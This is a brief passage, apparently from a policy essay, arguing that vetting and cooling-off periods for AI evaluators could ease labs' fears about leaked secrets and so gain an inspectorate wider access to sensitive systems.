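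Some restrictions may even help evaluators do their work. Labs worry that people with access to their systems will take secrets to a competitor, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that vetting and cooling-off periods could reduce that risk. A lab that trusts these protections has less reason to keep evaluators away from its most sensitive systems. The inspectorate might lose a few candidates who dislike the cooling-off period, but its remaining inspectors might see much more.
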